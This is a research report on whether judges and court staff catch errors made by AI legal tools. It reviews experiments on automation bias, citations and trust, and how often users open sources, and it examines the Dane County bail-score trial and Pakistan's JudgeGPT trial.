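There is little evidence that training in AI makes reviewers more selective. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, physicians in a randomised trial showed significant automation bias with an advanced language model even when it was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared wrong advice with error-free advice. All the participants had AI training, so the trial can measure the bias that remains after training but not how much bias training removes. A trial with Pakistani judges, covered in a later section, comes closer to answering that question for courts.

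A general warning that the tool makes mistakes would not help Ben, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, even a specific warning about gender and nationality did not make people follow the generic AI less often than the fair one.

General information about accuracy can still be useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For example, a reviewer who learns that a tool often misses returned payments knows to check for them. But this works only if the court has measured the tool's errors by type, because she can't tell from an overall error rate what to check.

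Warnings that vary from case to case could work better than warnings that stay the same. A trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes a design for 50 physicians that combines a baseline message about the model's accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal can help physicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones only if it tends to show lower confidence when the model is wrong. A signal that showed high confidence in a wrong answer would make the error harder to catch.

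### Does accountability help?

People may check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report* lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson cite research suggesting that people examine a system's output more closely when missing a problem would have serious consequences.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct changed little, so public scrutiny affected how often the judges followed the algorithm without making them better at using it.

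This is probably because a judge may face criticism for releasing someone who then commits a crime, while a needless detention goes unnoticed. Detaining is therefore the safest choice for the judge, especially if the judge can point to a recommendation to detain.

In default judgment cases, accountability could instead make reviewers too willing to accept the tool's approvals, because creditors' lawyers are likely to complain about wrong rejections, while wrong approvals usually go unreported. Holding a research attorney responsible only for reported mistakes would give her another reason to accept the tool's finding of "satisfied".

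## Do cited sources help reviewers catch errors?

Cited sources help reviewers catch an error when the sources reveal it and the reviewer opens them. In most settings where usage is recorded, people open few of the cited sources, and an unopened citation can make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Even a reviewer who opens every link will miss an error if the evidence against the recommendation is in a source the tool didn't cite.

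### Four questions about a citation

A reviewer can ask four questions about a citation, and each usually takes more work to answer than the one before. The table applies them to the imaginary debt file, where the tool marks the last payment date as proved, and to an AI answer about the law.

| Check | Debt file | Answer about the law |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there such a source? | Page 31 is a card statement | A legal database has a case with that name and number |
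| Quotation: does it contain the quoted words? | The entry for 14 June 2021 is on the page | The quoted sentence is in the opinion |
| Support: does it prove the claim? | The entry is a payment on this account, and a sworn declaration covers the statement | The sentence is the court's own ruling on the same legal issue, not its summary of a lawyer's argument |
| Contrary evidence: did the tool leave out something that changes the answer? | Page 47 shows that the bank returned the payment | A later decision overruled the case |

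Both recommendations are wrong, even though the sources they cite exist, are quoted accurately and support the statements they are cited for. One is wrong because the company sued a month too late. The other, a legal answer, relies on a case that is no longer good law.

Searching for contrary evidence is much harder than the other checks because the citation doesn't show reviewers where to look. The Los Angeles tool gives its model at most ten pages for each question, which leaves out about 45 pages of an average file. In legal research, the missing authority could be almost anywhere in the law.

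A finding with a sound citation is less likely to be wrong, but it still can be. In a made-up example, a tool makes 100 findings, and ten are wrong. One cites a page that doesn't exist, one misquotes its source, three cite a passage that doesn't support them, and five cite a passage that does support them but overlook contrary evidence. A reviewer who reads every cited passage perfectly will catch only the first five errors. To catch the other five, she would also have to search for evidence the tool left out.

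### Sources and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether sources make people less likely to accept wrong answers. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI answered every question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to web pages, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

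The last column uses the selectivity score from the previous section, which is the catch rate minus the share of correct answers rejected.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected correct answers | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | −5 points |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | +5 points |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | +3 points |

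Sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points and increased acceptance of correct ones by six. Explanations increased acceptance of both wrong and correct answers. The scores are low and some are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so intuition tended to favour the wrong answer.

Sources did less to stop people from accepting wrong answers when an explanation was also shown. The Los Angeles tool shows both sources and an explanation, and Worledge and colleagues cite Kim's study among their reasons for building citations into it. In the comparison closest to their design, adding sources to an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only six points.

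People opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that cited sources. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 20% for those who had none. Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of this gap may exist because more careful people opened more links. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but most people who opened one when Theta was wrong still answered incorrectly.

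Sources also made wrong answers seem better justified. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people rated its justification 2.8 out of 7 if it cited no sources and 3.9 if it did. Their confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4 with sources.

Some errors were visible without opening the sources. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, answered "yes" to a question about Brazil but gave figures that put the country at about half of South America's population. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. A court tool that prints the quoted evidence next to its finding may help in the same way, because a reviewer can see that the "payment" is labelled as a late fee. Three questions are too few to show how large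 the benefit would be.

A smaller body of evidence on data analysis supports the same conclusion. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two online experiments with a chatbot that answers questions about records such as customers' visits to a shopping site. The chatbot's citations link each claim to the analysis behind it. When the chatbot made occasional errors, participants appeared to rate its wrong claims as less accurate if they came with citations than if they came with program code or no explanation. When the chatbot made no errors, citations tended to make its claims seem more accurate.

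Kim's result applies most directly to errors of support, because the linked pages generally contained the information needed to correct Theta. The experiment did not test cases like the debt file, where the cited page supports the wrong finding. Its participants were members of the public answering trivia questions with an AI that was wrong far more often than the Los Angeles tool, so it does not show that research attorneys would see the same ten-point effect.

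### Citations as a sign of authority

Other experiments have measured trust instead of accuracy. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were bracketed numbers that showed a web address when participants pointed the mouse at them. For some participants, the addresses came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer.

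Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

The researchers concluded that even random citations raised trust slightly. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, they estimated that a citation raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and that making it random reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving about 0.13.

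The penalty for random citations is also hard to interpret. A random citation looked like a relevant one until someone pointed at it, and participants did that for only 193 of 1,976 answers. Most participants could not have known that the citations were irrelevant, so some of the penalty probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

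Ding and colleagues found lower trust in answers whose citations people had checked. People may check the answers they already doubt, so this does not show that checking reduces trust. Checking a random citation did not reduce a person's trust in later answers. Participants saw only a web address, so they may not have noticed that it was irrelevant. A reviewer who checks citations so carelessly would not become more suspicious of the tool.

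A much larger experiment gives better evidence that invalid citations can raise trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, on nine topics including gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. The increase was no smaller when the links were broken, invented or otherwise invalid.

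Li and Aral found a larger effect among people with less education, so it may be weaker among judges and lawyers. But legal training could also strengthen it, because lawyers learn to expect a citation after every statement of law and may find an answer more convincing when it has one. Neither experiment included a group of legal professionals.

These findings are compatible with Kim's, because trust is a rating of how good an answer seems, while reliance is whether someone accepts it. Kim's participants also thought wrong answers were better justified when they had sources, but they accepted those answers less often, partly because some people read a page that contradicted Theta. A citation can make an answer seem authoritative even if nobody opens it, but it can only help a reader catch an error if they open it, the source contains the evidence, and they notice it.

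The time it takes to check a source also matters. In Kim's experiment, people spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when they did not. A research attorney with 20 seconds per requirement does not have an extra minute, so she needs links that open at the right line.

### Four ways to display sources

Some designers hope that a better layout will encourage people to check. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question with help from a chatbot that cited its sources. Each person had to exchange at least four messages with it and cite at least four sources. The researchers compared four layouts:

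| Layout | How it worked | Average times a person opened a source | Average total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | A button revealed the list of sources | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | Pointing at a citation revealed a preview | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | Previews appeared below each answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | Previews appeared beside the matching text | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

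The chatbot showed each person about 26 citations, so people opened only a small share of them, even with the collapsible list. The layout had no significant effect on trust.

People opened the most sources in the layout that showed the least information. Hover cards let them read the title, website and a short extract without leaving the answer, and many apparently read no further. In court, a preview of the quoted line would save time when that line is enough to answer the question. It would be riskier when the line's meaning depends on something elsewhere on the page, such as a column heading that says "fees".

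The layout also affected the essays' critical-thinking scores, which an AI system assigned. Sidebar users scored lower than users of the collapsible list when the chatbot gave few citations, but higher when it gave many. Based on the published estimates, the crossover was at very roughly 18 citations. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar helped people keep track of sources they would otherwise have had to remember.

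This is weak evidence about catching errors. Participants were looking for material to use in an argument, and nobody measured whether they noticed false statements. The experiment's results also include no group without sources, so they compare ways of showing citations but don't show whether citations help. A sidebar might help a reviewer who is comparing several documents, but a court would need to test it with wrong recommendations.

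### How often people open sources

Usage records are better evidence of checking than surveys, because people may not remember or admit how little they checked. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from a panel of people whose Google searches sometimes returned an AI summary. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues analysed the logs of Asta, an AI research assistant for scientists (*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, 2026). Ouyang and Narechania recorded 12 students using nine chatbots (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 2026).

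| Source of the records | What counted as opening | How often |
|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | Clicking a source cited in the AI summary | 1% of visits to pages with a summary |
| Haddad and colleagues | Clicking through to a paper from a cited report | 3.8% of low-quality reports, 5.5% of high-quality ones |
| Ding and colleagues | Pointing the mouse at a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
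| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, where engagement was highest |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking at least one of three links | 26% of answers with sources |

The rates are not directly comparable, because some count single references and others count whole answers or page visits. People also had different reasons to check sources. Someone using Google may want only a quick answer, while Kim's participants had to decide whether Theta was right. But even when Ouyang and Narechania told students to judge whether each answer was accurate, the students ignored most of the references.

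Scientists using Asta clicked through to cited papers less often when the report was poor, as graded by a language model. A court would want the opposite, since weak answers need more checking. These clicks don't capture all checking, because Asta also shows supporting extracts inside the report. Users opened those extracts 27% more often on their fourth query than on their first. Haddad and colleagues interpret this as users learning they could verify claims there, which suggests that experience with a tool does not always reduce checking.

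People also vary widely in how often they check sources. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar split among 199 people who answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the particular answer.

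In a court, an average opening rate of 50% could therefore mean that every attorney checks half the citations, or that half the attorneys check all of them and the rest check none. In the second case, whether anyone checks the citations in a debtor's file depends on which attorney receives it.

None of these records come from court staff, who have a professional duty to check and may open far more sources. Worledge and colleagues recorded the law students' decisions, time and confidence, but did not publish a count of opened links. That count would also miss some checking, because the Los Angeles tool shows quotations on the review screen, where students could read them without opening the page. Reading a quotation is enough to notice some cases where it doesn't support the claim, but not to find a page that contradicts the claim.

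### Error rates of legal research tools

In the study *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three leading legal research products that used retrieval, asking more than 200 legal questions in 2024. They found hallucinations in about 17% of answers from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and in about 33% from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

The Stanford team did not limit hallucinations to invented cases. It also counted an answer if it stated the law incorrectly or claimed that a source supported a statement when the source did not. The headline rates combine these two problems, so they are not the share of citations that fail the support check. The questions also included deliberately difficult ones, such as those with a false premise, and the products have changed since the study.

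Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published a newer comparison in October 2025. Three other legal research products and ChatGPT each answered about 80% of its questions accurately, compared with about 70% for a group of lawyers. The test did not include Lexis or Westlaw and used different questions from the earlier test, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't measure how much the older products have improved. The newer results suggest that reviewers in late 2025 still had many wrong answers to catch, and that lawyers working without AI also made errors.

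How often a tool cites sources is a poor guide to how often it is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) examined chatbots' answers to news questions. Gemini 3 Flash gave at least one web address in 98.3% of its responses, GPT-5 in 97.8% and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, but these rates did not track the chatbots' accuracy. The study covered news rather than law, but a legal vendor could likewise truthfully advertise that every answer has a citation even if many of the citations don't support the text. The more useful measure is the share of cited statements that the source supports, as judged by a lawyer who has read it.

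People who know a subject well still find it hard to check AI answers against their sources. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers, one of them in law, use AI tools for their own work. The obstacles included answers that were unfaithful to their sources and uncertainty about which sources the tool had used. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than their answers referred to, so the reader has to work out which ones matter. The study had too few participants to show how common these problems are.

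### What software can check

Software can do most of the existence check. It extracts the case name, volume and page number from a draft, looks up the citation in a database of decisions and compares the name it finds with the name in the draft. Comparing names is necessary because an invented case may be cited with the volume and page number of a real one. The database may lack recent or unpublished decisions, so someone has to investigate when a lookup fails. This check would have flagged the invented cases in the court orders described earlier.

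Software is also suited to checking that quotations are exact, since it can search the source for the quoted words. The search has to allow for harmless differences, such as line breaks and scanning errors, but if it is too loose it could miss an omitted "not". The Los Angeles tool reduces this risk by replacing the model's wording with the text it finds in the file. A quotation check would not have caught the reversed outcomes in the New Jersey opinion.

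Deciding whether a cited source supports a claim usually requires legal judgment. A lawyer has to decide whether a sentence is part of the court's ruling or comes from a dissent, whether the facts are similar enough, and whether the decision binds the court hearing the case. In a debt file, she has to decide whether a declaration covers the statement attached to it. A second language model can compare a claim with its source and flag a likely mismatch, but its output is another recommendation that may be wrong.

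Some evidence suggests that a second AI opinion helps. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted another AI source were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. But the researchers had planted the chatbot's wrong answers, so there was no particular reason for another AI to repeat them. Two court tools that read the same badly scanned page, or use the same underlying model, could easily make the same mistake.

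People also have to use the checking feature. Google's Gemini has offered a "double-check" button that highlights claims in some responses and lets users click through to sources. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed Gemini users, and none of them pressed it. A court can avoid this problem for some checks by automatically verifying, in every draft, that each cited source exists and contains the words quoted from it.

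Software can help with part of the search for contrary evidence. Legal databases have long included citators, which list later decisions that discuss a case and warn when a court has overruled it. A citator would catch the overruled case in the first table. It would be less help if the tool had cited a valid but minor case and missed the controlling one, because the cited case would still be good law. A debt file has no citator. Software can search all 55 pages for other payment dates or words such as "returned", but it may miss an unexpected phrase, and a person still has to decide which record is right.

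In the example of ten wrong findings, perfect checks that the cited sources exist and are quoted accurately would catch two. Another three cite passages that do not support them. A reviewer who opened a quarter of the cited passages, about the rate in Kim's experiment, would on average see fewer than one of those three. The remaining five would pass every check of the citation itself, and she would find them only by searching the file or the law for evidence the tool left out.

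## What happened when working judges were given AI tools?

Two randomised trials have tested AI tools with judges deciding real cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a risk score did not make a judge's bail decisions measurably more accurate. In Pakistan, districts where more judges had trained on an AI assistant resolved more cases, with no rise in appeals. Neither trial measured how many wrong outputs the judges accepted.

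### The Dane County trial

At the first hearing after an arrest in Dane County, a judge chooses between releasing the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, and setting cash bail, which the person has to deposit before going free.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested whether the Public Safety Assessment improves this choice. The formula uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula combines those scores with other information to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. Every case had a recommendation, but the judge received it in only a randomly chosen half. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, all decided by the same judge.

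The judge departed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. The judge's decisions also matched most of the recommendations that were withheld, so agreement in the other 70% of cases doesn't show that the judge was following the tool. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 10 points. A court that shows its tool's output in every case can't make this comparison, so it can't tell how much of the agreement the tool caused.

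### Outcomes nobody can see

Cash bail is unnecessary if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Once a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond, whether the person paid or stayed in jail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. One is a missed risk, where a defendant released on a signature bond is arrested for a new crime. The other is unnecessary bail, where a judge sets cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again. Only missed risks appear in the records.

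Random assignment gets around this problem. Chance decided which cases came with a score, so the groups with and without scores should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of those people receives either a signature bond, which is a visible correct decision, or cash bail, which is a hidden error. If the score leads to 15 more correct signature bonds, it must also lead to 15 fewer unnecessary cash bails.

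In this made-up example, each group has 1,000 cases:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 550 | 565 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 150 | 155 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

change in errors = change in signature bonds followed by arrest − change in signature bonds not followed by arrest = 5 − 15 = −10

Using the score makes the judge miss five more risks but impose 15 fewer unnecessary cash bails, for a net reduction of ten errors. Nobody knows how many of the 300 cash bail decisions were unnecessary, but the net change can be calculated without that number.

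The method requires that scores the judge saw in earlier cases did not affect decisions in cases without a score. This is hard to guarantee when one judge handles both groups. If the judge learned something from the scores and applied it to all cases, the trial would understate their effect. The researchers used only first arrests to make this less likely, and they cite an earlier analysis that found no sign of it.

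The method also treats every new arrest as proof that the signature bond was a mistake. A judge who releases 100 people, each with a 10% risk of a new arrest, should expect about ten to be arrested even if every release was reasonable.

### No measurable gain in accuracy

The score made no significant difference to the judge's overall error rate, to missed risks or to unnecessary bails, either in the whole sample or in any racial or gender group the researchers examined.

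The score's small influence probably explains much of this. If it changed one decision in 18 and every change corrected a mistake, the error rate would fall by only 5.6 percentage points. Some of the changes were probably mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the formula recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. They found no clear sign that the judge chose well which recommendations to override.

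The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, but the researchers could calculate the best and worst results it might have produced. They could not calculate an exact result because the judge required cash from some people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond. Even with this uncertainty, the formula alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge did, and it would not clearly have missed fewer risks.

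Whether the formula is worse overall depends on how a court weighs the two errors. The judge was clearly better if one unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed risk. Below that ratio, it is unclear which was better, and the formula was not clearly better at any ratio tested. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source language model, which was also harsher than the judge.

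These interim results cover one judge and about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. A judge who makes more mistakes without the score might benefit more from seeing it. The researchers looked for types of cases in which showing the score would help, and found only a small group of defendants with many risk factors. Showing the score only in those cases would lower the error rate by about one percentage point.

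The trial cannot provide a catch rate, because half of the necessary information is missing:

| Formula recommends | Judge chooses | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | Signature bond | Whether the judge was right to override |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | Nothing about whether bail was necessary |
| Signature bond | Signature bond | Whether the recommendation was right |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | Nothing about whether the judge was right to override |

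The records show an error when a judge overrides the formula's wrong recommendation of cash bail, but not when the judge follows it, so nobody can count the errors that judges miss.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested a tool much closer to the research and drafting assistants now entering American courts. JudgeGPT is a chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it retrieves ten passages by keyword from about 129,000 rulings and statutes. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has been given, and footnotes in the answer link to the retrieved passages.

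The 1,559 judges in the trial had volunteered and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Comparison | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting. The lecturer showed them helpful and problematic answers, warned them about invented citations and taught them to check each answer against authoritative sources. The general course also covered the limits and biases of AI, but did not teach judges to use JudgeGPT.

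Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. After 40 weeks, judges who received it had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 in the general training group. Use later fell, from 692 of 1,326 registered users logging in during March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 in May 2026. Some may have moved to other chatbots.

In the follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the comparison group said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding JudgeGPT and a course in a court system where many judges already use other AI tools.

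### What judges asked for

The researchers used a language model to sort the judges' conversations by purpose. Judges asked for information, such as the meaning of a legal concept, in nearly 60% of prompts. In about a fifth, they had already made the decisions and wanted the tool to carry them out, for example by correcting the grammar of a ruling.

In another fifth of the prompts, judges delegated substantive work by supplying the facts and leaving the tool to choose the outcome, work out the reasoning or write the ruling. In one, a judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. The judge may already have had a view and wanted to compare it with the tool's answer. But a judge with no view of the case has little chance of noticing a wrong answer.

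Compared with general training, targeted training shifted judges' use of AI towards improving text and summarising documents, and away from open legal questions, which the course had described as especially prone to invented answers. This shift is sensible because judges can easily check a corrected version of their own text, while an answer about unfamiliar law may take hours to verify.

Training that teaches judges to ask an AI tool safer questions can still expose them to more wrong answers if it also leads them to use the tool more. Suppose a judge with general training sends 50 prompts, half of them open legal questions, while a judge with targeted training sends 200, of which 40% are open legal questions. The first judge receives 25 hard-to-check answers and the second receives 80.

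The trial did not measure whether training makes judges better at rejecting wrong answers, although it was a rare chance to do so. The model that sorted the conversations processed only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's replies. Mehmood and colleagues report logins and prompts but not how often judges opened the footnotes. Nobody compared the replies with reference answers, so it is unknown how many errors the judges received.

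### From individual judges to district courts

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers had to turn individual assignments into a measure for each district. They did so in three steps:

1. They counted the judges in each district who were in the first round of targeted training, in March and April 2024. There were 487 across the country.
2. They divided that number by all judges working in the district in 2023, which gave the share trained.
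3. They compared how the number of resolved cases changed in 2024 in districts with high and low shares, using records back to 2021. They adjusted for the national trend, the number of judges and vacant posts.

Their main estimate is:

extra cases resolved in 2024 = 9,239 × share of judges trained

At the median share, about 20%, this comes to 1,848 cases, which is 6.3% of the district average of roughly 29,200.

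The same formula implies that a district would resolve 32% more cases if all its judges were trained. But judges with targeted training sent only about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the trial decided about 27 cases a week. It is hard to see how so few prompts would raise a judge's total output by a third, even if they saved a lot of time on long rulings.

The district comparison is also weaker evidence than the randomised trial behind it. The trial randomised which volunteers trained first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Districts with many keen judges might have improved anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts before the trial, but they did not adjust for the number of volunteers.

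2024 was also an unusual year, because the number of cases resolved nationally rose by half, from 3.3 million to 5.0 million. The adjustment removes the average increase per district, but a large district growing at the national rate would still gain far more cases than a small one. If large districts had more trained judges, some of that growth could look like an effect of JudgeGPT.

The summary table in the July 2026 draft also lists an unexplained average of 1.68 and maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share should not exceed 1. The table may be mislabelled. If the analysis used those values, a few extreme districts could have strongly influenced the result. Mehmood and colleagues found a positive effect when they left out each region in turn, which is somewhat reassuring, but the 6.3% figure is still much less certain than the finding that targeted training increased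 use.

Judges with JudgeGPT did not report spending more time on legal research. If they resolved a third more cases in the same research hours, they spent about a quarter less research time on each one. The survey cannot show whether the tool did some of that work for them or they checked less.

### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

Mehmood and colleagues used appeals to test whether the faster work was also worse. Districts averaged about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure to the training, that rate fell by about 0.17, or less than 1%. This is evidence against a surge of complaints, but the appeal rate is a weak measure of how many rulings were wrong.

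A stable appeal rate can hide a change in the mix of cases. With 6.3% more cases and a slightly lower appeal rate, a district that used to resolve 1,000 cases would resolve 1,063, with about 20.4 appeals, one more than before. That is reassuring if the additional cases were as contentious as the rest, but if they were mostly easy cases that nobody would appeal, the other cases must have drawn more appeals than before.

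The records also stop in December 2024, after the first training round finished in April, so they may be missing appeals against rulings from late in the year. The recorded appeals went to other judges in the same trial courts. High Court reversals would be better evidence than appeals, because losing parties also appeal correct rulings, but High Court decisions can take years.

A wrong ruling is appealed only if the losing party notices the mistake and can afford to challenge it. Imagine 1,000 rulings, of which 50 are wrong. Losing parties appeal one in ten of the wrong rulings and 14 of the correct ones, which makes 19 appeals. Suppose an AI tool then raises the number of wrong rulings to 60 but makes them read more convincingly, so that only one in 15 is appealed. If losing parties still appeal 14 correct rulings, the total falls to 18, although there are ten more wrong rulings. In default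 judgments, the appeal rate could stay close to zero however badly the court reviewed the files.

People may also accept a decision because a human took part in it. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed. Participants were not assessing decisions in their own cases, so this is indirect evidence about appeals, but it suggests that a superficial review may not provoke many complaints.

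### Why better writing does not mean fewer errors

The trial also tested the quality of the judges' writing. Judges submitted about 4,000 of their own rulings as part of their courses. A language model compared the clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning of rulings that each judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

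Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the same pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so the model seems to judge writing about as consistently as a lawyer does. But the model and the lawyers saw only the rulings, not the case files, so they could not check whether a clear, confident ruling had misstated the evidence.

Mehmood and colleagues also counted references to statutes and precedents as a measure of legal argument, and found no significant change among judges with targeted training. A simple count includes invented precedents along with real ones, so the Indian order with four nonexistent cases would have scored higher than the same order without them.

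British evaluations have a similar gap. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study in a UK justice setting that examined how AI tools affected the people whose cases they helped to handle or decide. The evaluations it reviewed relied on users' own reports of time saved and satisfaction.

### Other evidence on risk scores

The Dane County result fits most other research on risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that these tools have had "at most modest" effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give the Dane County trial particular weight because most other studies compare courts before and after they adopt a score, and other policies may have changed over the same period.

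An analysis by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies and found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37% after courts introduced risk tools. A court that had jailed half its defendants would then jail about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak.

Judges may also pay less attention to scores over time. Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia and found that the influence of the state's algorithm decreased over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who describe the study, take this as evidence against automation bias.

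There is good evidence that judges do not follow scores blindly, but it doesn't show that they reject the right ones. In Virginia, judges were more lenient than the algorithm recommended with some defendants because of their age, marital status or job, but gave black defendants longer sentences than it recommended.

Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges gives some idea of what separates good overrides from bad ones. Judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will get into trouble. The study covered only 62 judges, so this pattern is tentative.

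Albright's study of Kentucky, which the review does not include, found a much larger effect on bail decisions, possibly because Kentucky's recommendations were state policy. The Dane County judge received recommendations in only half the cases and had less reason to treat them as the official answer. If so, a recommendation's influence depends partly on the authority a court gives it, and a modest effect in one court may be larger in another.

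### Do the findings apply to drafts and cited answers?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded legal research and drafting tools from their review, and judges may not treat these tools the way they treat scores. A bail judge can form an opinion without the score, as the Dane County judge did in half the cases. A judge who asks JudgeGPT what the law is may not know, and in that case she has no answer of her own to compare with the tool's.

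Rejecting a draft ruling also takes more work than rejecting a risk score, because a judge can ignore a score in seconds but has to rewrite the draft. However, an answer with citations gives the judge sources to check, which a risk score does not. Review could catch more errors in cited answers if judges open those sources.

With either kind of tool, the tool's accuracy on its own probably does not show how accurate a judge will be when using it. The Dane County formula was harsher than the judge, but showing it to the judge did not measurably increase unnecessary bail. A drafting tool could have the opposite problem. It could perform well in a vendor's test, but judges could miss its few errors and sign rulings that contain them.

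The Pakistani rulings give a first hint that judges adopt an AI assistant's text. Detection software classified 15% of the text in the comparison group's rulings as AI-generated, and about 8.5 percentage points more in rulings by judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training. The evidence for that increase is weak because it comes from only 191 judges and detection software makes mistakes. But a draft supplies the reasons that a judge given only a risk score would have to write, so the Dane County judge's willingness to disagree with a score is weak evidence that judges will read a draft carefully.

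## How can a court test whether its reviewers catch errors?

A court cannot work out from its ordinary records what share of errors its reviewers catch, so it needs a test. It can plant known errors in test files, compare reviewers with and without the tool, show reviewers the tool's output in a random half of live cases, or have someone recheck a sample of finished work. These tests measure different things, and all of them take staff time.

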